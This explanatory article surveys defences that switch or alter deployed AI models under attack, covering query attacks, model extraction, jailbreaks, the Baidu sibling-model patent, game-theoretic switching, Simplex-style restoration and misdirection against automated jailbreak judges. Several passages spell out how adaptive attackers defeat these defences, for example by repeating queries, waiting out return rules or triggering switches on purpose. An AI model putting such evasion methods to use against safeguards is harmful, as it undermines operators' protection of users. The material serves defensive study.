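# Switching or altering a deployed AI model during an attack, and restoring it afterwards

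## What it means to change a model during an attack

A deployed AI model is a trained model that an operator has put into service, so that outsiders can send it inputs, called queries, and receive its outputs. A query may be a photograph to classify as acceptable or obscene, a program file to label harmless or malicious, or a question for a chatbot. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates attacks on a model during training from attacks on a deployed model. Someone attacking a deployed model may have only query access, which is the same ability any customer has to submit inputs and read the outputs.

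An operator who suspects such an attack can block the sender, or keep answering but change the model or the answers. A *switch* means answering with a model other than the one normally deployed. A less capable replacement is called a *fallback model*. An *altered answer* is one that the operator deliberately changes or degrades because the request looks suspicious, with or without a change of model. *Restoration* means returning a request, a conversation, an account or the whole service to the normal model. A system's *defensive state* at any moment is whether a defence is active, for whom, and which model or rule is producing the answers.

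### Why a fixed model favours the attacker

Once training ends, a model's parameters normally don't change. An image classifier gives the same photograph the same score on Monday and on Friday, so whatever an attacker learns on Monday still holds. *FlexLLM* (Chen, Guo and Yan, 2024) describes how attackers query a fixed language model until they know enough to compromise it, and how an attack that has worked once keeps working because the model has not changed. Three kinds of attack benefit from this.

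An *adversarial example* is an input changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. *MTDeep* (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017) gives the example of a bank's digit reader that reads a "1" on a cheque as a "9". An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate the required change. An attacker who can only query the model has to find it by trial and error, in a *query attack*, which sends many requests and uses each answer to choose the next. If the service returns a confidence score, the attacker alters a few pixels at a time and keeps the changes that lower the score. If the service returns only a verdict, the attacker can still search along the boundary where the verdict changes. According to NIST, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

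*Model extraction* means training a copy of a model on its answers. When the target is a language model, this is usually called *distillation*. The attacker may want the copy itself, to avoid the cost of developing the original. They may also use it to build adversarial examples, at leisure and out of the operator's sight, before sending them to the real service. This works because an input that fools one model tends to fool others, a property called *transferability*. In one test by Sengupta and colleagues, images of handwritten digits altered to fool one network succeeded 88 per cent of the time against that network and about 64 per cent of the time against two networks of quite different design.

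Someone attacking a chatbot usually wants an answer that the model has been trained to refuse. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) defines a jailbreak as transforming an unsafe request into a prompt that keeps the harmful intent and gets past the model's safety training. Attackers rarely stop at one try. They reword the request or approach the subject over several turns, and they learn from refusals which wording to drop. But they also have to judge whether an attempt succeeded, and a fluent reply can be wrong. A defender can therefore use *misdirection*, giving a harmless answer that looks like a success so that the attacker misjudges the attempt.

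### From moving networks to moving models

A *moving target defence* keeps changing the system under attack so that what the attacker has learned goes out of date. The name comes from computer security, but the idea is older. *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) traces it to fault-tolerance research of the 1970s, including n-version programming, in which several versions of a program perform the same function so that a failure in one need not bring down the service.

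The term "moving target defence" came into wider use in 2009, when the US government was looking for ways to "change the game" in computer security. The *National Cyber Leap Year Summit 2009 Co-Chairs' Report* (2009), from NITRD, the federal programme for networking and computing research, made it one of five new directions, under the motto "Attacks only work once if at all." According to the report, networks kept the same addresses, software and settings for long periods. Attackers could therefore study them for as long as they liked, and could spend heavily on an attack because they could reuse it elsewhere.

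The remedy needed two components, a "space to move" and a "mechanism to move". The space consists of alternative ways to do the same job, which have to differ from one another because identical copies share the same flaws. The mechanism determines when the system switches between them, either on a schedule or in response to an event. NITRD also named the main difficulty, which is keeping a constantly changing system dependable for users and maintainable for owners.

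Sengupta and colleagues applied the scheme to neural networks in 2017. They trained several networks for the same task and picked one at random for each image, so that an attacker could not know which network would classify it. Picking the networks with equal probability worked poorly because it selected the weakest as often as the strongest, which can leave the operator worse off than using a single good network. The researchers therefore made some networks more likely to be picked than others.

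Cho and colleagues require that the number of possible settings be vast, so that an attacker cannot try them all. Computer networks can meet that condition by changing their addresses, but the pools in *MTDeep* were too small to meet it, with three neural networks for handwritten digits and six for photographs. Some later designs replace the pool itself from time to time, but they are rare. Ryan, Kurlandski and Mathews (2026) searched the literature for *Towards moving target defense for IoT malware detection* and found that only four of 122 papers of interest describe generating new models while the service is running.

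Researchers later applied the idea to language models. In *Jailbreaker in Jail*, Chen, Paliwal and Yan (2023) drew answers from several chatbots and filtered out the unsafe and unresponsive ones. A year later, *FlexLLM*, by Chen, Guo and Yan, kept one model but changed its decoding settings and system prompt at each run. Decoding settings govern how the model picks each next word from the likely candidates, and the system prompt contains the standing instructions that precede the user's text. A developer who rents a model through another company's interface controls little else, so this approach suits people who cannot train or swap models. An attacker who patiently queries the target motivates the design, but the paper assumes a weaker one, who prepares prompts on a separate open model and has no access to the target.

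### Four choices

Every defence of this kind involves four choices, whether or not its designers discuss them: what triggers it, what it changes, whom the change affects, and when normal service returns.

The *trigger* is the signal that makes the defence act, such as a classifier's flag, a run of similar queries or a query count. Cho and colleagues call a defence reactive if it moves on an alert and proactive if it moves on a schedule. A reactive defence does nothing about attacks that its detector misses, and it also acts on *false positives*, legitimate requests that the operator treats as attacks. A proactive defence needs no detector, but it burdens everyone even when nobody is attacking. Long intervals between moves give the attacker time to finish, while short ones waste resources and disrupt the service. Some rotating machine-learning defences replace their models after a set number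 of queries, called the *query budget*, instead of after a set time.

A defender may change the model, the scores it reports or the text it writes. The model's behaviour can change even if its parameters do not. The self-evolving framework of 2026 leaves the language model unchanged and adds an external memory, which starts empty and accumulates safety rules from earlier jailbreak attempts on the system. *HoneyTrap* (2026) changes the text, using one component to give suspected attackers replies that seem useful but are evasive.

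That last example goes beyond moving target defence, which Cho and colleagues distinguish from deception because a moving system confuses the attacker without supplying false information. They say deception can take fewer resources but works only until the attacker recognises it, after which the operator can fall back on moving. The distinction also matters for honest users whom the operator wrongly suspects. After a *visible response*, which shows users that the defence has acted, they can complain or go elsewhere, but a *hidden response* gives them no such notice, so they may rely on a degraded answer.

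The change can apply to one request, one conversation, one account or everyone. A narrow change doesn't affect other users, but an attacker with two accounts can compare the changed model with the normal one. A service-wide change prevents this comparison, but it makes the service worse for every customer because of one attacker.

When to restore normal service is the choice designers discuss least, partly because earlier defenses had no preferred configuration to restore. In a network that hops between addresses, one address is as good as another, and returning to an old one would make whatever the attacker had learned about it useful again. Restoration becomes a problem only when the operator prefers one configuration, as with a commercial chatbot that falls back to a weaker model. The operator then wants to restore the better model, but the attacker also wants it back because they have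 already studied it.

*Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (Rashid and Such, 2023) gives three terms for the resulting behaviour. Suppose someone sends the same input *X* repeatedly, and let *y* be the first prediction.

- A *static* defence always returns *y*. An ensemble whose members vote is static in this sense, however many models it contains.
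- A *dynamic* defence may return *y* now and a different *y′* on a later query, with no particular event in between.
- A *hybrid* defence returns *y* until some condition holds, such as an exhausted query budget. It then alters itself, and from that point the prediction may be *y′*.

(Here "hybrid" has Rashid and Such's meaning; Cho and colleagues use it for a defence that moves both on a schedule and on alerts.) The definitions fit classifiers better than chatbots. Most chatbots pick their words partly at random, so two different replies to one question do not indicate a defence, and an observer has to compare many replies before inferring a change. How much an attacker can infer matters because an *adaptive attacker* knows or guesses the defence and plans around it.

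### A complete design: the Baidu patent

*System to Mitigate Against Adversarial Samples for ML and AI Models* (Jia, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) describes all the parts of a defence against query attacks in which the attacker reads confidence scores. The defence protects a cloud service that filters images or detects malware for paying clients. Baidu's US subsidiary filed the application in June 2019 and obtained US patent 11,216,699 in January 2022.

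The service stores incoming queries and scores each new one for similarity to the same client's earlier queries. The reasoning is that a query attack consists of near-copies, each altered slightly differently, whereas ordinary customers mostly send unrelated material. For images, the inventors propose combining three measures: the number of pixels that differ, the sum of the differences, and their root mean square. All three increase as images become less alike, but the alarm is supposed to sound when similarity is high, so a working system has to invert them. The patent omits this step and gives no value for the threshold.

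A variant compares each query with those from all clients over a set period. This could catch an attacker who spreads an attack across many accounts, but it could also flag unrelated users who upload the same popular picture.

Above the threshold, the service marks the client as adversarial and stops sending its queries to the normal model, which the patent calls the target model. Later queries go to siblings of the target, models from the same training effort with slightly different settings. The simplest way to get siblings is to keep the last three checkpoints, the copies of a model that engineers save during training. In the inventors' example, the three siblings score one obscene image at 0.90, 0.91 and 0.906, so the client still learns that the image is obscene. But the service picks a sibling at random for each query, so the score varies for reasons unrelated to the attacker's alterations.

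Suppose the attacker brightens one patch of the image, and this lowers every sibling's score by 0.002. Against a single model, the attacker needs two queries to see the score fall from 0.900 to 0.898. Against the three siblings, the "before" score may be 0.900, 0.906 or 0.910, and the "after" score may be 0.898, 0.904 or 0.908. Three of the nine equally likely pairs show a rise, so the wobble leads the attacker to the wrong conclusion a third of the time.

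An adaptive attacker can get around this defence because three siblings can produce only three scores for any one image. The attacker repeats an image until all three scores have appeared, which takes five or six queries on average, and does the same with the brightened version. Comparing the two sets then shows that each score fell by 0.002. On these assumptions, the defence increases the number of queries needed for a comparison from two to about eleven. Repeating images also helps the attacker detect the defence, since an identical image that starts to receive different scores is a sign that the trigger has fired.

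The inventors want siblings that barely differ from the target, which creates two other weaknesses. First, an attacker who relies on verdicts alone loses little, because the siblings are meant to give the same verdicts and would disagree only on images close to the boundary. Second, successive checkpoints offer hardly any of the diversity that the 2009 report described as essential. If adversarial examples often transfer between networks of different design, they should also transfer between two checkpoints of the same network. Jia and colleagues report no experiment showing how much protection remains.

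In the terms above, the trigger is a run of similar queries, the change affects the model and through it the scores, the scope is one client, and the response is hidden. The patent describes two arrangements for the remaining choice, restoration. In one, the service sorts each query separately, sending normal ones to the target model and suspicious ones to a sibling. This needs no rule for restoration, because the client's next normal query goes to the target model. In the other, which the patent's first claim protects, the service marks the client and sends its subsequent queries to the siblings. The patent provides no way to remove the mark, whether through an expiry date, a set number of innocent queries, or review by a person. The only further step, in the second claim, is to block the client's additional queries.

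The omission does limited harm to a client marked by mistake, such as a shop that uploads dozens of nearly identical product photographs, as long as the service does not go on to block it. The siblings are about as accurate as the target, so the shop might notice a difference only if its own software applied a cut-off of, say, 0.905. The image from the patent's example would then pass on one upload and fail on the next. The same open-ended mark would do far more harm in a service whose alternative model is much weaker, because the shop would get worse answers for as long as it remained a customer.

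## Mathematical models of when to switch and when to switch back

The Baidu patent does not give a value for its alarm threshold or a rule for removing the mark from a client. Game theorists and control engineers have studied when to switch and when to switch back, mostly for computer networks and machines rather than AI models. Their results depend on assumptions about the attacker, some of which are false if the attacker is patient.

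### Random switching as a game

*A Moving Target Defense against Adversarial Machine Learning* (Roy, Chhabra and colleagues, 2019) models random switching as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other observes it before responding. The defender commits to a probability for each available model. The attacker knows these probabilities, but not which model will answer the next request, and chooses the attack with the highest average success. *MTDeep* (Sengupta and colleagues) uses the same kind of game and assumes the attacker knows the probabilities because anyone who probes a service for long enough can estimate them.

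Suppose an operator has two image classifiers, A and B. Attack *a* fools A on 90 per cent of inputs and B on 20 per cent, while attack *b* fools A on 30 per cent and B on 80 per cent. If the operator always uses the same model, the attacker can choose the stronger attack against it and succeed 90 per cent of the time against A or 80 per cent against B. If the operator instead chooses between the models at random with equal probability, each attack succeeds 55 per cent of the time. No other mixture does better, because using A more often raises the success rate of *a*, and using B more often raises that of *b*.

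Now give the attacker a third attack, *c*, which fools both models on 85 per cent of inputs.

| | Always A | Always B | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack *a* | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| Attack *b* | 30% | 80% | 55% |
| Attack *c* | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Attack *c* succeeds 85 per cent of the time against every possible mixture. The operator would lose no more by always using B, so mixing no longer helps. Mixing helps only if the models have different weaknesses, and it helps less when attacks transfer more readily between them.

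Sengupta and colleagues call this property of a pool differential immunity. For each attack, they take the gap between its success rates against the most and least vulnerable models, add 1 to both the gap and the higher rate to avoid dividing by zero, and divide the first by the second. The pool's score is the lowest result for any attack. On this scale from 0 to 1, the example scores 0.63 with two attacks and 0.01 once attack *c* is available. The real pools in *MTDeep* scored only 0.29 for handwritten digits and 0.34 for photographs, although the three networks used for digits differed considerably in design.

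Mixing networks still reduced errors. On images of digits, the best single network misclassified 88 per cent of the attacked images, an even mixture 76 per cent and the best mixture 70 per cent. The best mixture used one network two-thirds of the time and another 6 per cent of the time. In those proportions, all three attacks do about equally well, so the attacker gains nothing by switching attacks. On photographs, the best mixture classified 42 per cent of attacked images correctly, against about 20 per cent for most single networks.

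The researchers then repeated the digit experiment with adversarial training, which adds attacked images with their correct labels to the training data. The strongest attack on each network succeeded 20, 37 and 40 per cent of the time. The strongest attack on an even mixture of the three would succeed about 23 per cent of the time, so the mixture would be worse than always using the best network. The published success rates imply that the best mixture would use two of the networks in a ratio of about 60 to 40 and reduce this to 16 per cent. The paper gives 24 per cent for its optimised mixture, but this must be the figure for the even one, because an optimised mixture cannot do worse than the best network alone. These differences are weak evidence, because Sengupta and colleagues tried the most effective attack on only 20 images.

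Each model added to the pool improves accuracy under attack by less than the one before. Roy and colleagues assume that each model has a matching attack that reduces its accuracy to zero, while every other model keeps some share *s* of its accuracy. They call this share transferability, though a high value means that attacks transfer poorly. If *K* models all have accuracy *a*, choosing among them with equal probability keeps an accuracy of *s* × *a* × (1 − 1/*K*). With *a* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.6, two models keep 0.24, three keep 0.32 and ten keep 0.43, and no pool can exceed 0.48. In simulations with three models of varying accuracy, Roy and colleagues reached about 0.5 at best, when attacks hardly transferred and the penalty for switching was small.

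Both games limit the attacker to a fixed list of attacks, each built against one model. A real attacker could try to build an attack that works against the whole pool, as attack *c* does, and having more attacks to choose from can only help the attacker. The games also count only one attempt, but an attacker who resends an image gets a new draw each time. Independent researchers have tested this weakness.

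### Switching only on suspicion

Constant mixing lowers accuracy for honest users, because the best model no longer answers every request. Using the photograph mixture from *MTDeep* for all traffic would reduce accuracy on ordinary images from the best network's 95.5 per cent to about 91.7 per cent. A trigger avoids most of this loss by switching only for suspicious requests. Cho and colleagues recommend scheduled changes while the defender knows little about the attacker, and changes triggered by alerts once the attack pattern is clear.

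How well a trigger works depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attack, and the detector catches 95 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of legitimate requests. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are attacks, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 legitimate requests. Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged requests, about 9 per cent, are attacks. The other 91 per cent are legitimate requests that are switched to the fallback model unnecessarily.

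Catching every attack would barely change the share of switched requests that are attacks, but reducing the false positive rate to 0.1 per cent would raise it to 49 per cent. At the original rates, the operator switches about ten and a half honest requests for each attack. Switching is worthwhile only if stopping one attack is worth more than giving that many honest users a worse answer. This condition is much easier to meet when the fallback model is almost as good as the normal one.

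An operator could make fewer mistaken switches by waiting for two flags in a row. If the same rates applied to senders, so that one sender in 1,000 was an attacker, and the detector's errors were independent, about 90 per cent of the switched senders would be attackers. The real figure would be lower because errors on one customer's requests usually have a common cause, as with the shop that uploads near-identical product photographs. Waiting also gives the attacker an extra answer from the normal model.

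The assumed detection rate of 95 per cent is also doubtful, since attackers can design inputs that evade the detector as well as fool the model. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that detecting such inputs is closely linked to classifying them correctly. If a detector labels the original image correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within a distance ε, it can be converted into a classifier that never rejects an image and correctly labels every altered version within ε/2.

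The classifier first runs the detector on the altered image and uses the detector's label if the detector accepts the image. Otherwise, it searches all images within ε/2 of the altered one until it finds one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. The search always succeeds because the original image is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. The image it finds is at most ε/2 from the altered image, which is itself at most ε/2 from the original, so it is within ε of the original. Within that distance, the detector accepts only images that it labels correctly, so the label is correct. Error-correcting codes work on the same principle, since a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

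The search would take far too long to be practical, but the proof is useful for checking whether a claim is plausible. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the results for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. One detector reportedly achieved 75 per cent accuracy on small photographs against alterations of size 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75 per cent accuracy against alterations of size 1.45, but the best existing classifier had only 30 per cent accuracy at that size. Most of the designers had not tested their detectors against adaptive attackers, and other researchers later broke many of them.

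The claims would be less surprising if a classifier with unlimited computing time were much easier to build than a fast one. Tramèr doubts this, because training data seems to limit robustness more than computing power does, and the construction needs no extra data.

For a defence that acts only after detection, the result means that building a reliable trigger is almost as hard as building a robust model. Tramèr counts a rejected attack as a success for the defender, but a defence that switches to a fallback model still returns an answer. An attack that the detector catches may therefore still succeed unless the fallback model also resists it.

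The proof applies to detectors that judge one input at a time, and to alterations whose size can be measured as a distance from the original input. Tramèr notes that it does not extend to adversarial patches, such as conspicuous stickers or printed shapes. It also does not cover triggers that detect runs of similar queries, as in the Baidu patent, or triggers that detect jailbreaks, since a reworded request has no obvious distance from the original. Such triggers may be easier to build, but the proof does not show that they are.

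### When to return

After a switch, the operator has to judge when the attack is over. Switching back too early exposes the normal model to an attacker who is still there, while doing so too late gives honest users worse answers for no benefit. Any restoration rule, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, makes one of these errors less likely and the other more likely.

Suppose the fallback model does 1 unit of harm an hour to honest users, and an attack on the normal model does 20. If changing models did no harm, the operator should use the fallback whenever the probability of an attack exceeds 5 per cent. But if the estimate hovered around 5 per cent, the service would keep changing back and forth. Suppose instead that each change does 2 units of harm and that the operator expects conditions to stay the same for four hours. A change then has to prevent at least 0.5 units of harm an hour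 to be worthwhile. The operator should switch to the fallback above 7.5 per cent, return to the normal model below 2.5 per cent, and keep the current model between these thresholds. Engineers call this hysteresis, and a thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 works the same way.

The probability that an attacker has taken over a system is hard to estimate. In *Adaptive Learning for Moving Target defence*, Datar and Dujardin (2025) study a game in which the defender detects only some of the attacker's probes and never knows for certain whether the attacker has taken over. The defender can reimage the system (reset it to its original state), but incurs a penalty for doing so. If each probe has a 10 per cent chance of success and the defender detects them all, the probability of a takeover is 41 per cent after five probes and 65 per cent after ten. They prove that the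 defender's best strategy is to reset the system once this probability passes a threshold.

The attacker's best strategy also has a threshold: in the model, the attacker knows the defender's estimate and stops probing when it gets high enough. This is a serious problem for an operator who takes a quiet period as a sign that the attack has ended. Suppose an attacker who is still probing would set off the detector in half of all hours. Six quiet hours then reduce the probability of an attack from 50 per cent to 1.5 per cent, which is below the return threshold in the example above. But if the attacker has stopped on purpose, those six hours are no evidence that the attack has ended.

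Resetting a computer also achieves more than restoring an AI model does. Datar and Dujardin assume that reimaging wipes out everything the attacker has gained. An attacker running a query attack keeps the model's answers and can resume where they left off when that model comes back.

### The price of moving and the length of stay

Other games limit how soon and how late the defender can move. In *Optimal Timing of Moving Target Defense* (Li and Zheng, 2019), the defender chooses the next configuration and how long to keep it, within a minimum and a maximum. Engineers call the minimum a dwell time. The attacker notices every change immediately, guesses the new configuration and needs some time to break in. If the guess is right half the time and breaking in takes three hours, a five-hour stay leaves the system compromised for an average of one hour. A three-hour stay prevents this but requires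 more changes. The model assigns a penalty to every change and can also assign one to restoring the configuration that was already in use.

Li, Shen and Zheng (2020), in *Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense*, tested a more general version on four combinations of programming language and database for a web application. They took the damage and difficulty of each attack from published vulnerability scores. They took the switching costs from an earlier study of web applications and added a fixed update cost to each. As they gave these costs more weight, the best time to stay in a configuration before switching rose to the maximum of 2.6 time units. When they increased the weight further, the defender did best to keep one configuration and update it regularly, which the model still counted as switching.

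Ignoring switching costs hurts the defender. In these network games, the equivalent of *MTDeep*'s even mixture is uniform random switching, in which the defender picks each configuration with equal probability, regardless of the cost of switching to it. *A Factored MDP Approach To Moving Target Defense* (2024) tripled the switching costs in simulations of a web application. Every strategy became less adaptive, and uniform random switching lost the most.

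Roy and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for machine-learning models. The defender should stay with the current model if the penalty for switching is at least as large as the accuracy that the alternatives would keep under attack. In the earlier example with *s* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.8, this threshold is 0.48, equivalent to nearly half of all answers being wrong. It is this high because Roy and colleagues assume that a defender who doesn't switch has no accuracy left to lose. An operator whose normal model withstands some attacks should stop switching at a much lower penalty.

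An attacker can learn a fixed dwell time. In their game, Li, Shen and Zheng assume a myopic attacker, who knows when the current period will end but picks the best attack for that period without planning beyond it. A patient attacker could wait for a more vulnerable configuration. Random intervals, which Cho and colleagues include among the possible schedules, would make the moment of return harder to predict, but an attacker would still know that the return was coming.

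### Handing back control in the Simplex architecture

Control engineers face the same problem when a machine falls back on a simple controller that is safe but cannot finish the job. Their standard design is the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008), citing a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha, describes it as a way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another. An advanced controller that nobody has proved safe normally runs the machine. A decision module switches between it and a baseline controller that is simple enough for engineers to verify. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains that the decision module and the baseline controller keep the system safe, so engineers can design the advanced controller for performance.

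*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a rover whose baseline controller only brakes. The braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, so a rover travelling at 4 metres per second and slowing by 2 metres per second every second needs 4 metres to stop. While every obstacle is further away than that, the rover is in the "recoverable region", where the baseline controller can still prevent a collision. The decision module checks each command from the advanced controller and switches to the baseline controller if the command would take the rover out of this region in the next time step.

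In the traditional design, the baseline controller then keeps control permanently. Phan and colleagues replace the advanced controller with a neural network and add a condition for returning control to it. One version simulates the network and the machine for the next *T* steps and returns control only if no new switch would be needed in that time. A simpler version waits until the machine is at least a distance ε from the boundary at which the module would switch. Both conditions require more than the absence of a reason to switch to the baseline, which keeps the system from switching back and forth. The exact values of *T* and ε made little difference in the experiments.

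Phan and colleagues also try to correct the network before it returns. While the baseline controller runs the machine, the network continues to propose commands, and the system retrains it with a penalty for unsafe ones. They tested this kind of penalty on a simulated pendulum from 1,000 random starting positions. Networks trained with the penalty issued no unsafe commands, while networks whose unsafe commands had only been overwritten during training issued them in every run. An AI operator could likewise train the normal model on the attack before restoring it, so that the attacker would face a changed model.

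Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, warn that alternating between two controllers can make a machine unstable, and suggest hysteresis or blending as remedies. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) uses blending, in which the output is a weighted average of both controllers' commands. The paper gives pacemakers as an example of a device sensitive to sudden changes. An operator could average the scores of two image classifiers this way, but not the replies of two chatbots.

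### An attacker who can wait

The safety guarantee in Neural Simplex requires a verified baseline controller, an accurate model of how the machine responds to commands, and full knowledge of the machine's current state, none of which an operator under attack has. Nobody has a comparable proof for a fallback chatbot or image classifier, and the fallback may fail along with the normal model if attacks transfer between them. No instrument measures what an attacker has learned or plans to do next in the way that sensors measure a rover's speed and its distance from a wall.

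Prediction fails for a different reason, which is that an attacker can send innocent requests for *T* steps and resume the attack at step *T* + 1. Simulating the next *T* steps works for a wall because a wall does not adapt to the rule for returning control. Even without an attacker, the design can fail if its model of the machine is inaccurate. *RSimplex*, by Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, points out that physical failures can change a machine's dynamics so much that the original Simplex design no longer works.

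In Phan and colleagues' system, the choice of return condition does not affect safety, because the decision module will always switch again in time. An AI service lacks this guarantee if a single answer can do the damage, or if the trigger for switching needs several queries before it activates. In either case, every return to the normal model gives the attacker some unprotected answers.

An attacker can also trigger the switch on purpose. If one detected attack moves the whole service to the fallback model for an hour, 24 well-timed requests a day can keep everyone off the normal model. With a longer dwell time, the attacker needs even fewer requests. Switching only the account that sent the attack prevents this, but the attacker can then continue from another account.

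Some of the engineering carries over. Nesti and colleagues run the monitor and the safe controller in a protected part of the computer, separate from the neural network, so that an attacker who breaks into the network's software cannot disable them. The University of Illinois' *Attack-Resilient Simplex (ARSimplex) Architecture for Autopilot System* also describes an architecture with separate normal and secure environments. A minimum dwell time remains useful because it limits how often the service can change models, whatever the attacker does.

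Switching also slows the attack down. Suppose that a query attack needs 1,000 queries, that the trigger fires after 50 and that each switch lasts a day. An attacker with one account can send 50 queries a day to the normal model and will finish on the twentieth day, while an attacker with 20 accounts can finish on the first day. The delay protects the model only if the operator uses the time to change it before restoring it.

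## What a refusal tells an attacker: a probability model and its test

When a chatbot blocks a request, it usually replies with a refusal, and most refusals are similar enough for a simple program to recognise. An attacker who sends thousands of prompts can therefore discard the refusals automatically and read only the remaining replies. Soosahabi and Namsani (2026), in *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*, calculate how much this helps the attacker and what changes if the operator uses misdirection instead of refusals.

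In Soosahabi and Namsani's design, a detector reads every answer before the user sees it. When it flags an answer as harmful, a small separate model writes a replacement that looks cooperative but contains nothing useful. The trigger is a classifier's flag, and the altered answer is a hidden response. Unflagged answers still come from the normal model, so the operator needs no rule for restoring it. *HoneyTrap* and other systems use similar replies, but Soosahabi and Namsani also explain mathematically why such replies should work.

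### An attacker with an automated judge

The model describes an attacker who has automated most of the work. One program writes prompts and sends them, and an AI model called the judge reads each reply and decides whether the prompt worked. Judges make mistakes, so a person then checks some of the replies that the judge accepted. The attack succeeds if at least one check confirms a harmful answer. Five quantities matter most:

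- The defence's miss rate, *d*, is the share of harmful answers that the detector lets through.
- The judge's miss rate, *j*, is the share of harmful answers that the attacker's judge wrongly rejects.
- The judge's false-success rate, *f*, is the share of ordinary harmless answers that it wrongly accepts.
- The fooling rate, *m*, is the share of misdirecting replies that the judge accepts as successes.
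- The verification budget, *k*, is the number of accepted replies that the attacker can check by hand in one round of the attack.

### Why blocking fails in the long run

Soosahabi and Namsani analyse the worst case for the operator, in which the model would answer every one of the attacker's prompts harmfully if no detector intervened. An attempt then works if the detector misses the answer and the judge does not, which has probability *d*(1 − *j*). The judge never mistakes a refusal for a success, so every reply it accepts is genuine and a single check is enough. The probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

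1 − (1 − *d*(1 − *j*))ⁿ.

Suppose the detector misses 5 per cent of harmful answers and the judge misses 10 per cent. Each attempt then has a 4.5 per cent chance of working (0.05 × 0.90), so the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of succeeding within 100 attempts (1 − 0.955¹⁰⁰). A better detector only increases the number of attempts needed. If it misses 1 per cent of harmful answers, the attacker has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding within 100 attempts and a 99 per cent chance within 500.

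This formula assumes that the attacker learns nothing from a refusal except that the attempt failed. Real attack programs also use the judge's verdicts to choose their next prompts, so their chances may improve as they go. Their attempts may also depend on one another or differ in how likely they are to succeed. According to Soosahabi and Namsani, the result holds as long as each attempt's chance of producing a reply that the judge accepts stays above a fixed minimum.

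An operator who bans the account or repairs the model during the attack can break that condition. If repairs halved the 4.5 per cent chance after each attempt, the attacker's overall chance would stay below about 9 per cent however long the attack lasted.

### Why misdirection sets a ceiling

Now suppose that the operator replaces the flagged answers with misdirecting ones, and that these fool the judge half the time. Out of 100 attempts, the detector misses five harmful answers, and the judge accepts 4.5 of them on average. The detector catches the other 95, and the judge also accepts 47.5 of their harmless replacements. The attacker now has 52 apparent successes, of which only 8.7 per cent are real. In general, the real share is

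*g* = *d*(1 − *j*) / [*d*(1 − *j*) + *m*(1 − *d*)],

and an attacker who can make *k* checks succeeds with a probability of at most 1 − (1 − *g*)ᵏ. The number of attempts does not appear in this expression, because further attempts add real and false successes in the same proportion.

| Attempts | Success under blocking | Success under misdirection, one check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 21% | 8.4% |
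| 20 | 60% | 8.7% |
| 100 | 99% | 8.7% |

The ceiling depends on how many replies the attacker can check. Five checks raise it from 9 to 36 per cent, and an attacker who checked all 52 would be back at 99 per cent. Misdirection lets through the same number of harmful answers as blocking, and protects the operator only by making those answers hard to find.

Much of the contrast also comes from the worst-case assumption. Suppose instead that only one prompt in ten would draw a harmful answer from the undefended model, that the judge wrongly accepts 10 per cent of ordinary harmless answers, and that the detector never flags a harmless one. The judge's mistakes then add many false successes to the attacker's list even under blocking. With one check, the ceiling is 4.8 per cent under blocking and 3.2 per cent under misdirection, so misdirection makes little difference. If the judge wrongly accepts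 only 1 per cent of harmless answers, the ceilings are 33 and 7 per cent. Misdirection therefore helps most against an attacker whose judge is otherwise reliable.

### Six judges and 500 requests

To estimate the error rates, Soosahabi and Namsani took 500 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test collection, and produced one harmful answer and one misdirecting reply for each. Each misdirecting reply has a friendly opening that suggests the model is willing to help, a passage of about 200 words, and a closing question that invites the user to continue. To write the passage, the system shuffles the words of the request, adds others, and has a small model expand the result into coherent text. This keeps the passage on the subject without answering the request.

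The researchers also tried telling a model without safety training to write misleading replies. Some of its replies were actually harmful, so this method would have created the problem the defence was meant to prevent.

Six judges scored every answer ten times. Three were general language models with written scoring instructions, and three were classifiers trained for the task. Their average miss rates for harmful answers ranged from 1 to 21 per cent. The HarmBench classifier mistook the harmless, misdirecting replies for harmful answers 43 per cent of the time, the lowest rate, and Llama Guard 3 did so 98 per cent of the time. A judge that makes this mistake almost every time may be reacting mainly to the request.

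The miss rates are probably too low, because the researchers kept a harmful answer only if at least four of the same six judges scored it highly. They rewrote the 47 answers that failed this test until they passed. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges with human verdicts on 596 answers. A trained classifier missed 2.6 per cent of the harmful ones, but three general chat models missed between 35 and 94 per cent.

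Soosahabi and Namsani point out that low estimates of miss rates make the attacker's judge look better than it is. But the same estimates are also used for the operator's detector, where they favour the defence. If the detector in the worked example missed 20 per cent of harmful answers instead of 5, the misdirection ceiling would rise from 9 to 31 per cent. Attackers can also try to raise the detector's miss rate. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, harmless framing around an unchanged harmful text made the chat-model judges reverse their verdicts between 57 and 100 per cent of the time.

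Soosahabi and Namsani then put the estimates into their formulas, using five of the judges in turn as the operator's detector and all six as the attacker's judge. They allowed 100 attempts and one check. Under blocking, the upper bound on the attacker's success was above 94 per cent in 16 of the 30 pairings. Under misdirection, it was never above 17 per cent. These figures are calculated from the measured error rates using the model, so they depend on the model being right and cannot confirm it.

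### Complete attacks on 50 goals

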